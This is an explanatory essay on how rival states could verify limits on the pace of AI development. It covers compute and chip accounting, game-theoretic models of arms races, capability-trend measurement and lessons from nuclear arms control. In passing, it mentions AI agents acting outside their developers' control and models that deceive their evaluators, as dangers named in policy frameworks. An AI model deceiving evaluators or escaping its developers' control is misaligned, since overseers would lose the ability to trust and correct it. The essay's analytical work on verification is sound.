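# Detecting when a country accelerates AI development too fast: the verification problem in AI arms races

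## The race, the possible limits and the need to check them

In an AI arms race, states hurry to develop artificial intelligence because each fears the lead that a rival might gain. The United States and China, the two leading states, both have reasons to want a slower pace, including AI agents that act outside their developers' control and the use of AI for hacking or building biological weapons. But a government that slows down alone may let its rival take the lead, and an agreement to slow down together helps only if each side can tell whether the other is keeping it. The verification problem is how to tell. Observers have to detect over-acceleration, which is AI development that runs faster than allowed by a stated baseline, such as an agreed limit.

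By late 2026, the heads of two competing AI companies had called for a slowdown. Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, asked for slower improvement of AI models in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In November, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI system may become, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed the same month to establish "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) gives no details of their content or timing. As of early December, neither government had announced an agreement that limits the pace of AI development.

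### What goes into a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. To build one, a developer needs specialised chips, data centres, good algorithms and researchers who know what to try next.

AI chips, such as graphics processing units (GPUs), do thousands of calculations in parallel. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), they outperform ordinary processors by several orders of magnitude at matrix multiplication, the most common operation in AI work. Large American companies, led by Nvidia, design most of these chips, and Asian firms such as TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea operate most of the factories. Very few firms can do either job. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of chokepoints in the supply chain, attributes about 86 percent of AI accelerators to a single firm and 92 percent of the most advanced chip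 fabrication to Taiwan. Those shares come from a 2021 source and have probably changed since, but nobody disputes that the industry is concentrated.

Developers wire thousands of these chips together in data centres, which they need not own and which can be in another country. The Chinese developer Moonshot relies heavily on overseas data centres with Nvidia chips, according to an analyst in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). A person familiar with the company told reporters that its major releases, now roughly six months apart, could come more than a year apart if it lost all access to those data centres. One unnamed source is thin evidence for the exact figure, but one would expect less compute (the processing capacity used to train and run models) to slow the release of new models.

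Chips differ a great deal in speed, so analysts convert counts of them into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same processing performance. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported that in January 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI put the world's stock at more than 15 million H100e, which together need over 10 gigawatts of power, about twice what New York City consumes. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* gives a higher estimate for the end of 2025, with 20 million H100e sold and 16 million in operation, assuming that a chip takes one quarter to get from sale to use. It also gives a best guess that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million, which is under a quarter of the operating stock. Even a perfect count of a country's chips would therefore give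 only an upper limit on its frontier development, because most chips are used for other work or by other organisations.

Training creates or improves a model. It begins with pretraining, the long and expensive run that gives the model its basic abilities, and continues with post-training, which refines its performance on particular tasks. The usual measure of a run's size is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps, that the chips carry out. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts the largest runs of 2024 at around 10²⁵ FLOP. If training compute has continued its long-run trend of doubling about every six months, the largest runs two years later are about sixteen times that size.

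A developer can complete the same training run with fewer chips by running them for longer, as a rough calculation shows. An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training, and a large cluster might achieve 40 percent of that in practice. Ten thousand H100s would then perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and finish a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about 29 days. One thousand would need about 290 days. A limit on the size of a run and a limit on the number of chips are therefore different controls, and a state could comply with either one while approaching or exceeding the other.

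Inference means running a finished model. Some inference serves customers, but developers also run models internally to write code and help design the next generation. Amodei believes this feedback loop has made progress much faster since roughly the summer of 2026. If he is right, chips used for inference also accelerate development, and a treaty that counted only training runs would not cover them.

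Another input is algorithmic efficiency, the capability that a given amount of compute yields, which rises as researchers find better techniques. Moonshot credits the gains in its Kimi K3 model to changes in the model's architecture. American companies suspect some Chinese developers of distillation, which means training on a stronger model's outputs without permission, but Moonshot denies that this explains Kimi K3. Whether gains come from architecture or distillation, a fixed cap on compute becomes looser every year because the same number of operations produces a better model. Researchers are the easiest input to redirect. UA.News reported that when Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, it moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety and compliance, while smaller-scale internal research continued. Even a publicly announced pause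 can therefore leave some development under way.

### The vocabulary of arms control

In arms control, states that remain rivals agree to limit the weapons they build, test or deploy. An AI agreement could set a compute threshold, which is a number of operations above which a developer must declare a training run, obtain a licence for it or not carry it out. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes such thresholds for a coalition led by the United States and China, which would check them by tracking AI chips. Wasil and colleagues also consider limits on the size, number and location of data centres.

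Monitoring means collecting information about what another state does, and verification means using that information to judge whether the state is keeping a particular commitment. For example, taking a satellite photograph of a large new building with heavy cooling equipment is monitoring, while concluding that the building is a data centre and exceeds what a treaty allows is verification. The same photograph may prove a breach of one treaty and be irrelevant to another, so vague commitments are hard to verify even with excellent pictures.

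States have a few standard ways of getting the information. A declaration is a state's own account of its sites, chips and large training runs. An inspection is a visit by foreign or international officials, with the host's consent, to check that account. National technical means are the methods a state uses to collect information remotely, such as satellites and signals intelligence, which don't need the observed state's permission. Wasil and colleagues extend this last term to whistleblowers, customs records, financial intelligence and energy monitoring, because a government can pursue all of these without the suspected state's approval. They add a newer group of methods built into the hardware, in which chips would report their location or unauthorised use.

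These tools work best together. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes, uses satellite images both to evaluate what states tell it and to plan its visits. Declarations also lower the burden of proof. Once a state has submitted a list of all its large data centres, an observer who finds an unlisted one does not need to establish what the chips inside are doing, because the omission is already a breach.

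According to Wasil and colleagues, good verification would very probably detect a violation, and would do so before the violator gained any meaningful advantage. How early and how reliable detection must be for a treaty to work depends on why states race, as two simple games illustrate.

### Two games

Suppose states A and B each choose between restraint and racing, and neither knows the other's choice when choosing. The numbers below are invented scores for how good each outcome is, with A's score first. Only their ranking matters until the calculations further down.

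| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma. If B restrains, A gets 3 from restraint and 5 from racing. If B races, A gets 0 from restraint and 1 from racing. A does better by racing in both cases, and so does B. They end up with 1 each, although both would get 3 if both restrained. Trust does not help, because A values a lead more than shared safety and would race even if it were certain that B would hold back.

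Observation matters only when the states play this game repeatedly, because each can then threaten to resume racing for good once it catches the other in defection (breaking the limit to gain an advantage over a side that keeps it). Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a state gives to the next round compared with the present one. Permanent mutual restraint is worth 3/(1 − δ). A breach that stays hidden for k rounds brings 5 in each of them and 1 in every round after that, for a total of (5 − 4δᵏ)/(1 − δ). Restraint is worth at least as much as cheating when δᵏ is ½ or more. With δ at 0.9, a state gains nothing by cheating if the other side finds out within six rounds (0.9⁶ is 0.53), but it does gain if discovery takes seven (0.9⁷ is 0.48).

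To see how reliable detection must be, suppose instead that a breach has a fixed chance q of being detected after each round. Cheating then brings no net gain when q is at least (1 − δ)/δ, which is only 11 percent for the same δ. Deterrence can therefore work with surprisingly poor detection, provided that the cheat cares about the future and can still be punished in it. The second condition is the weak point for AI, because if a few hidden rounds could bring a decisive and permanent advantage, the threat of later punishment would not deter cheating.

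The reward for racing alone could fall from 5 to 2 while the other payoffs stay the same, perhaps because the leader in an unsafe race is the first to lose control of its own systems.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is an assurance game. Each state now prefers mutual restraint to every other outcome, so neither wants to cheat on a partner that holds back. But a state will still race if it expects the other to race, because racing then gives it 1 and restraint gives it 0. If A thinks B will restrain with probability p, restraint is worth 3p to A on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so A restrains only if p is above one half. Doubt about each other is therefore enough to keep two states racing even if both want to stop.

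Here observation can remove the reason to race without any threat. Suppose A starts out 40 percent confident that B is holding back, and an inspection would expose a racing B 60 percent of the time and never wrongly accuse a B that is holding back. If the inspectors find nothing, A's confidence rises to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4), or 62.5 percent, and restraint becomes the better choice. B needs the same reassurance about A. A state in this position has its own reason to let inspectors in, as far as it can without revealing secrets, whereas a state in the prisoner's dilemma that plans to cheat wants to keep them out.

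Reassurance can be more demanding, however. If restraining while the rival races is a disaster, valued at −4 instead of 0, A must be more than five-sixths sure that B will restrain before it holds back. The earlier inspection is then no longer good enough. If A starts out 40 percent sure, as before, inspection would have to catch a racing B about 87 percent of the time.

### Which game is being played

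It is unclear which payoff table describes the United States and China. Amodei thinks AI developed too fast could escape control, which lowers the payoff for racing alone. He also thinks democracies must not let authoritarian states reach powerful AI first, which makes the payoff for being overtaken very low. Together, these views give an assurance game in which each country would hold back only if it were very confident that the other would too.

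*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects differing views on the dangers of a race to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across most valuable tasks). Sarah Kreps sees the danger in a long ambiguous period in which states misjudge each other's capabilities and intentions, and suggests that a faster and more transparent race could be safer. Miles Brundage objects to the speed itself, because rivals in a hurry cut corners on safety and security. On Kreps's view, observing rivals is valuable with or without a limit on pace. Brundage's objection gives states a reason to want a limit, since a state that cuts corners brings part of the danger on itself. Karl Mueller points out that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, whether or not they are right. The scores in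 the table therefore represent leaders' beliefs.

Such beliefs do not always follow the evidence. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead over China would make them comfortable with slower development. Nobody had a clear answer, and the policies she looked at implied that a larger lead is always better. Evaluations over the previous year had consistently placed Chinese models behind American ones, yet the talk of China "catching up" continued. Qian's explanation is that people who fear losing a race seize on whatever confirms the fear, including signs with little bearing on frontier models. The calculation above assumed that A becomes more confident when inspectors find nothing. But a government that reads an empty report as proof of good concealment will keep racing, however good the inspectors are.

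## What counts as developing AI too fast

A government that accuses a rival of developing AI too fast has to say what pace would have been acceptable. It could point to a limit both sides agreed to, the fastest pace safety work can keep up with, or the largest lead it is willing to let the rival take. A state can exceed one of these limits without exceeding the others, and observers need different evidence for each.

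### An agreed limit

An agreed limit is the easiest baseline to apply because the parties have written it down. Under the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, no state may train a model using more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring. Nobody may keep the equivalent of more than 16 H100 chips together outside a monitored facility. Observers would have to count the operations in each run and the chips in each building, but they would not need to know how capable the resulting models are.

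A state can therefore breach such a limit without being near the frontier. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Repeating that run would breach this treaty, even though developers have since released far better models. The same limit also allows more capable models as algorithms improve, and Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. This is why the treaty also restricts research into better algorithms. But inspectors have no unit for measuring research, so they would have to rely on methods such as interviews and whistleblowers.

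An agreement could also consist of claims about particular chips. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the engineering firm Amodo, gives examples: that the chips run only inference, that the model on them has passed certain tests, or that a training run follows agreed code and data. Each claim is true or false on a given day, and an observer couldn't tell from any of them how fast the state's AI is improving.

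### Capability growing faster than safeguards

A state can also be developing AI too fast if its models gain dangerous abilities before anyone can control them. Observers would have to measure both what the models can do and how well the safeguards work, but no common scale exists for comparing the two.

Some proposals avoid the comparison by using triggers. In Amodei's version, as Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, described it to The Indian Express, an independent evaluator with an employee's level of access would work inside the company and test models during training. A checkpoint would take effect once a model showed one of the specified dangerous capabilities. US law does not require this. China's national safety framework names similar dangers, including models that improve themselves or deceive their evaluators, but it is only guidance. The binding Chinese rules apply to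 companies that offer an AI service to the public. Regulators can inspect such a company's training data and algorithms, but no outside evaluator has a continuing role during development. A model that a lab kept for its own use might therefore become too capable for its safeguards without coming under those rules.

Even an evaluator with good access may not be able to tell whether a developer has crossed a threshold. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, saw a private version of Anthropic's report for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the company's models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A foreign government would have to make the same judgement without the private data.

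### A lead that a rival cannot tolerate

A state could keep to its agreements and safety standards and still advance faster than a rival will accept. Observers would then have to estimate how large its lead is, how fast the lead is growing and how soon the state could turn it into power. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that a lead would not automatically become power, because a state with artificial general intelligence would still have to find uses for it that are worth their cost. It also warns that the arrival of such a system might be neither distinct nor observable.

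The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into a single scale, gives a rough measure of the lead. In Epoch AI's scores from the start of September 2026, the best American model, Claude Fable 5, scored 162.5 and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, scored 157.3. American developers passed that lower score in March, a little over four months before Moonshot released Kimi K3. The uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap slightly, so the real gap could be much smaller or larger.

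Whether four months is too much depends on the rival, and testing AI models can't settle it. Qian found nobody in Washington who could say how large a lead over China would be comfortable. CNAS recommends that the United States hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing artificial general intelligence, which suggests that Washington does not yet know at what point it would intervene.

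### Pace, level and intent

Level is how capable a country's AI is on a given date. Pace is how quickly that level rises, and intent is what the country means to do with its AI. A country that is far behind can still be improving faster than the leader.

If the United States and China both doubled their pace, the five-point gap between them would stay the same, but China would need about two months instead of about four to reach the present American level. A rival that measured the lead in months would think it had shrunk, even though neither country had gained on the other. Both might still be developing AI faster than their safeguards can keep up.

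Intent is harder to observe, and pace is a poor guide to it. Zhao notes that a company whose funding depends on showing growth has a reason to release products faster, while one whose computing costs exceed its funding may postpone training. Several Chinese developers are on the stock market or reportedly heading there, so a burst of releases from them could come from pressure to please investors, without any order from Beijing. Intent doesn't matter under a compute limit, since a run above 10²⁴ FLOP is a breach whatever the state wants the model for, but it matters a great deal to a government that fears a sprint for dominance.

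### Four cases

The baselines give different verdicts on the same behaviour, as four simple cases show.

| What the state does | Breaks an agreed limit? | Outruns safeguards? | Intolerable to a rival? | What outsiders see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles its data centres to serve consumers | Only if the limit covers chips or data centres | No | Possibly, because of what the chips could do later | A great deal of construction |
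| Keeps compute flat while AI does much of the research | Only if the limit covers research | Yes, unless safety work speeds up equally | Yes, if the lead grows large enough | Almost nothing before a release |
| Cuts safety testing and changes nothing else | Only if the agreement requires tests | Yes | Only if the rival fears an accident | Little, except perhaps earlier releases |
| Merges its companies into one national project | Not by the merger alone | It depends on how the project is run | Quite possibly | The merger, unless the state hides it |

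The data centres are the easiest of these changes to see and among the least likely to be a breach. Running existing models for more customers does not make any model more capable. However, chips that serve customers can also train models. Doubling the number of chips cuts the time for a training run by about half, so the state could move much faster if it later switched the new chips to training. A rival that objects to the data centres is objecting to a use of the chips that has not yet happened.

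The flat-compute case has a partial real-world counterpart. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's own version of the ECI, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's compute may not have been flat, but METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to the company's use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty.

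Photographs of data centres would not have revealed this speed-up, and interviews might have exaggerated it. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff guessed that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, partly because making individuals faster does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. Whether safeguards can keep up with such a speed-up depends on how much AI also helps the people who work on safety.

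When a state cuts safety testing, its models improve at the same pace as before but its safeguards fall behind. Suppose a state cuts testing from three months to one and releases each model two months earlier. If the trend is 14 index points a year, its public models will appear to jump ahead by about 2.3 points, then improve at the old pace. An observer who measures only capability might report a sprint for a few months and never notice the missing tests.

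A national project changes who controls the work but does not necessarily change its pace. Three companies of equal size could pool their chips and carry out a training run three times as large as any of them could manage alone, without buying new chips. They could also stop duplicating each other's research. But they would no longer feel pressure to compete with each other, and a large merger can slow everyone down while it is under way. Safety could improve if the project no longer had to rush products to market, or get worse if secrecy shut out independent testers. A rival would probably still suspect a sprint, because the merger puts every leading researcher under the government's direction. The agreed limit would not help the rival check that suspicion until the project started a run above it.

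### Measuring excess over trend

A rival could try to avoid these arguments by comparing a state's progress with the historical trend and counting anything faster as too fast. This would require a scale for measuring capability and a trend on that scale, and neither is very reliable.

METR measures models by their time horizon, which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) estimated in January that the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. In a year, these rates would multiply the horizon by about 3.6, 7 and 17. The choice of period matters a lot, because a state whose models improved at the 131-day rate would be progressing 50 percent faster than the trend since 2019 but about a third slower than the trend since 2024.

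The measured speed of progress also depends on which tasks are used. When METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, because estimated horizons fell for older models and rose for newer ones. GPT-5's rose by 55 percent. The revision made progress look about a quarter faster, although no model had improved. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reports that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases. A state's AI development would seem unusually fast while its models were moving through the easier range.

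The tasks also no longer measure the best models reliably. METR has warned since May 2026, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They think capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but that models did worse where the work required judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

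The ECI depends less on any one set of tasks. Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* put its growth at 15.5 points a year in December 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 13 to 18. Epoch AI's newer estimate, based on September 2026 data, is 14 points a year since September 2024. The essay *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where modelling assumptions determine the size of each step, so five points near the top of the scale may not be the same improvement as five points lower down.

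Suppose a state starts to improve 50 percent faster than a trend of 15 points a year. In three months it gains about 5.6 points instead of 3.75, an excess of about 1.9. With the newer trend of 14 points a year, the excess is 1.75.

Differences of that size often appear for other reasons. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 had 144.6 points in an earlier edition of Epoch AI's scores and 146.5 in the September edition, so re-estimation alone moved it by 1.9 points. New releases also raise the best score unevenly. Between early March and late April 2026, it rose by 3.2 points in seven weeks, almost 70 percent faster than the trend. In the next seven weeks it rose by only 0.8 points, less than half the trend. An observer would have reported a sprint or a slowdown depending on which of these periods they looked at.

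Epoch AI's own forecast includes a wide margin for this scatter. For a record-setting model released on 3 December 2026, the trend predicts 168.8 points, with a 90 percent prediction interval of 165.2 to 175.0. Growth 50 percent above trend would add 7 extra points a year, so record-setting models would take more than ten months to rise from the trend line to the top of that range, which also widens with time. Several models in a row above the line would be better evidence than one, but record-setting models have appeared only about once every seven or eight weeks, so there would usually be only one or two in three months.

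Larger changes do show up eventually. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and compared how well each curve predicted later results. It also checked that more frequent releases were not creating a false impression of faster progress. Three measures showed strong evidence of a speed-up, with reasoning models (which work through a problem before answering) improving two to three times as fast as earlier models. Epoch AI published the analysis in April 2026, 19 months after the first reasoning models came out, and still could not give a precise growth rate. The fourth measure showed no speed-up, and the other three mostly cover mathematics and programming, where computers can check the answers.

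All of these measures may also exaggerate what AI can do in practice. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the tasks AI completes reliably inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. If he is right, a state could be far above the benchmark trend and still gain little that a rival needs to fear. Naam's evidence covers only a few months and mostly one company, but it concerns real work, which benchmarks usually don't measure.

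A more basic difficulty is that these trends rest mainly on models that outsiders can test. METR publishes a time horizon only once a model is public, and it does not claim to cover all the most capable models. This affected the estimate for Anthropic. The company's documentation for Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7 times the earlier pace, and METR's figure rose to 1.9 because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The blogger Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could have argued that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump.

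Access to unreleased models helps, but METR's estimate of Anthropic's current pace still ranged from 1.3 to 3 times the old one. Infobae reported two of METR's reasons for caution: the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that outsiders and policymakers struggle to judge the rate of progress because most research happens inside the leading companies, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic had invited METR in, but a state that wanted to hide rapid development could keep its best models secret, and outsiders would measure only the pace of the models it released.

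## Why a nuclear build-up is easier to observe

States have more practice at observing nuclear weapons programmes than at observing any other kind of arms race. People who doubt that anyone could verify a limit on AI often start from the contrast between the two. Their argument has six premises:

1. Nuclear inspectors count physical objects, whereas AI progress depends partly on ideas, which nobody can count.
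2. Making and testing nuclear weapons leaves distinctive physical traces, and developing AI does not.
3. Forbidden AI work looks the same as permitted AI work.
4. Anyone who has a finished AI model can copy it, whereas every nuclear weapon needs its own material.
5. Governments build nuclear weapons, but private companies do most AI development.
6. A state can complete a breach of an AI limit before its rivals have time to detect it and respond.

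If all six premises are true, a rival's AI development is harder to detect than a nuclear build-up, and missing it is more dangerous. But some of the premises are much weaker than others, and nuclear programmes have been harder to observe than the argument implies.

### How states check nuclear agreements

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) covers three kinds of nuclear agreement. In non-proliferation agreements, such as the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to build any. They declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check the declarations. In arms limitation agreements, the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) capped or banned certain missiles, bombers and warheads. They checked each other with satellites at first and later with inspections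 as well. Test bans forbid some or all nuclear explosions, and states monitor compliance mainly with remote instruments that detect shock waves and radioactive particles.

Baker found no known major failure by the strongest system of each kind, although weaker predecessors did fail. This record is limited evidence that the strongest systems work, because few states have tried to cheat them. No state is known to have built a secret plant for bomb material while under the IAEA's strictest agreements, and few people think Washington or Moscow ever kept far more long-range weapons than a treaty allowed. The systems may have deterred cheating, or the states may not have wanted to cheat. Any violation that remained secret would also be missing from the record.

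### What observers have to count

New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Its predecessor had assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, whereas New START had inspectors count the warheads on actual missiles. The hosts declared how many warheads each missile at a base carried, and the inspectors chose one missile to check. As Baker describes, the hosts opened the missile's front end but put a soft cover over the warheads, so inspectors could count them without learning their design.

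Each country could make ten such visits a year to bases with deployed weapons, and eight more to other sites. Suppose the host country had secretly put extra warheads on one missile in ten, and each visit checked one missile at random. Ten visits would have a 65 percent chance of finding at least one overloaded missile, and twenty would have an 88 percent chance.

Even this count depended on a convention. Each bomber counted as one warhead although it could carry many more, and the treaty worked because both sides accepted this rule. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*). Satellites can still find missile silos, but neither country can now use the treaty to check how many warheads the missiles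 inside carry.

The IAEA has a harder job because it must account for nuclear material instead of finished weapons. Its basic unit is the significant quantity, which it defines as the approximate amount from which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses during manufacture. The amounts are 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 (the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction) in highly enriched uranium, 75 kg of uranium-235 in low enriched uranium, or 10 tonnes of natural uranium. According to Baker, critics argue a bomb could need between half and one eighth as much.

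Inspectors make quick, rough measurements of many containers of this material, which would reveal a large theft from a few of them. They also measure a random sample much more carefully, which would reveal small thefts from many. For the most sensitive material, the IAEA aims for a 90 to 95 percent chance of detecting a diversion, which means the removal of material from its declared use. NPPP (2014), a working paper from the Nuclear Proliferation Prevention Project at the University of Texas, reports considerable doubt that the agency can detect the loss of a bomb's worth in time at plants that process nuclear fuel. If a plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and can measure it to within 1 percent, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, so the loss of one could go unnoticed.

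Chips are easier to account for because they can be counted individually and can carry serial numbers. Baker suggests that inspectors choose serial numbers at random from a data centre's list and ask to see those chips. If 1 percent of the listed chips were missing, a sample of 230 would have about a 90 percent chance of including at least one missing chip, whether the list had 20,000 entries or 200,000.

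Setting a threshold for chips is much harder than setting one for nuclear material. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, as in the draft treaty on superintelligence, corresponds to about 1,000 H100s running for 29 days. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, as Epoch AI estimates, the same result would take about 170 chips after one year and fewer than 30 after two. The IAEA and its critics have disagreed by a factor of two to eight about how much material a bomb needs, but physics limits the answer to a fairly narrow range. The parties to an AI agreement would have to revise its limits every year or so to keep up with better algorithms, which inspectors cannot count.

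### Physical traces

A nuclear explosion is hard to hide. The International Monitoring System, a network of about 300 stations, detected all six of North Korea's announced tests. It operates even though the comprehensive test ban it serves has never come into force. Small underground tests are harder to identify. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts how the 1963 test ban left out underground tests after Washington and Moscow failed to agree on inspections.

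Enriching uranium, which means raising its share of uranium-235, leaves evidence. Centrifuges scatter tiny particles of uranium, and inspectors can wipe a surface with a cloth and send the cloth to a laboratory to check for them. The IAEA found unexplained uranium particles this way at three undeclared sites in Iran.

Testing an AI model releases nothing like the radioactive particles or shock waves that reveal a nuclear test. Developers test a model by running it on chips, and from outside this looks like any other computing. Fujimoto and Benz point out that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards. No comparable method yet exists for showing in advance that an AI system will cause harm.

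Large training runs still leave plenty of traces. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy about 29,000 H100s for 100 days. At the average power use implied by Epoch AI's figures for the world's stock of chips, those H100s would draw about 19 megawatts. A centrifuge plant is compact and draws little power by industrial standards, so a large AI data centre may well be easier to find than a secret enrichment plant. The data centre is harder to interpret, though, because ordinary computing also uses power and produces heat.

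The chip industry's concentration also helps observers of AI development. One company supplies most AI accelerators and Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, whereas many countries have uranium or nuclear facilities. Baker lists this as a major difference between the two cases. A government that recorded sales at the source would know where most new chips went first, though it could lose track of them later. It would also have to find the millions of chips that developers bought before the records began.

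Frontier AI training at today's scale leaves physical traces, but research that needs few chips does not. Neither leaves a trace that appears only when someone breaks the rules.

### Telling forbidden work from permitted work

Nuclear inspectors have had to deal with look-alikes too. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the longer-range SS-25. Their first stages looked alike from outside, and a sealed SS-25 canister could have held an SS-20. However, an SS-20 carried three warheads and an SS-25 carried one. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors used this difference, measuring the neutrons the warheads gave off to identify the missile without opening the canister.

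American monitors also watched the exits of the Soviet plant that assembled the SS-25. About 30 of them lived nearby, but they never entered the plant. They inspected anything leaving it that was large enough to contain a banned missile, usually by looking and measuring, and could use an X-ray scanner when that was not enough.

Both methods depended on a physical difference between the missiles, but a cluster training a forbidden model may contain exactly the same chips as one serving customers.

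*Dual Use Deception*, by Vaynman and Volpe, offers a theory of when such similarities prevent agreement. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It is high when the two look different, come from different production processes, appear in different places and take a long time to convert between. Integration is how far the technology is embedded in a state's armed forces and economy, and it is high when the technology has many uses and is cheap to adopt. Observers need a closer look when distinguishability is low, and that look reveals more secrets unrelated to the agreement when integration is high. High and low levels of each produce four situations, shown here with one example of each.

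| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| High distinguishability | Long-range missiles since 1970: states could limit them without inspections | Warships: states limited them and relied on their own intelligence |
| Low distinguishability | Nuclear material: states accepted close inspection | Biotechnology since 1953: states agreed a ban but no inspection system |

Missile silos are among the easiest weapons sites to observe, but long-range missiles were not always easy to check. In 1964, American satellites could find Soviet launch sites, but the Soviet space programme used the same rockets and launch pads as the military. The United States wanted inspections to tell them apart, the Soviet Union refused, and talks on a missile freeze failed. By the early 1970s, space rockets had become larger and still launched from well-known pads, while missiles had moved into underground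 silos. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed limits on long-range missiles. Vaynman and Volpe attribute the change mainly to these visible differences and much less to better satellites.

Biotechnology is the hardest to monitor. Daley gives the example of a fermenter, which may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then built an enormous secret weapons programme, much of it inside an organisation that outwardly did civilian pharmaceutical work. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious, but the convention did not provide for inspectors, and they did not learn how large the programme was until a senior scientist defected in 1989. A state could similarly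 hide forbidden AI development inside an ordinary technology company.

Nuclear technology is harder to verify than arguments about AI tend to assume, because the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb. A senior American official wrote in 1967 that outsiders could often find nuclear facilities but usually could not tell what went on inside without inspecting them. The same is broadly true of data centres. Nuclear inspections were acceptable because nuclear plants are largely separate from everything else. West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear technology, but did not mention any danger to military secrets outside the nuclear industry.

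AI scores badly on both measures. Civilian and military models can share the same pretraining, chips and buildings, and an operator can switch between uses by changing the software. AI also has uses across the whole economy and most military activities. Vaynman and Volpe therefore put it in the "dead zone", where observers need close access but states find it too risky to grant. They suggest that states restrict each other's use of AI instead of its development. The drawback is that a state can respond to a violation only after the damage is done.

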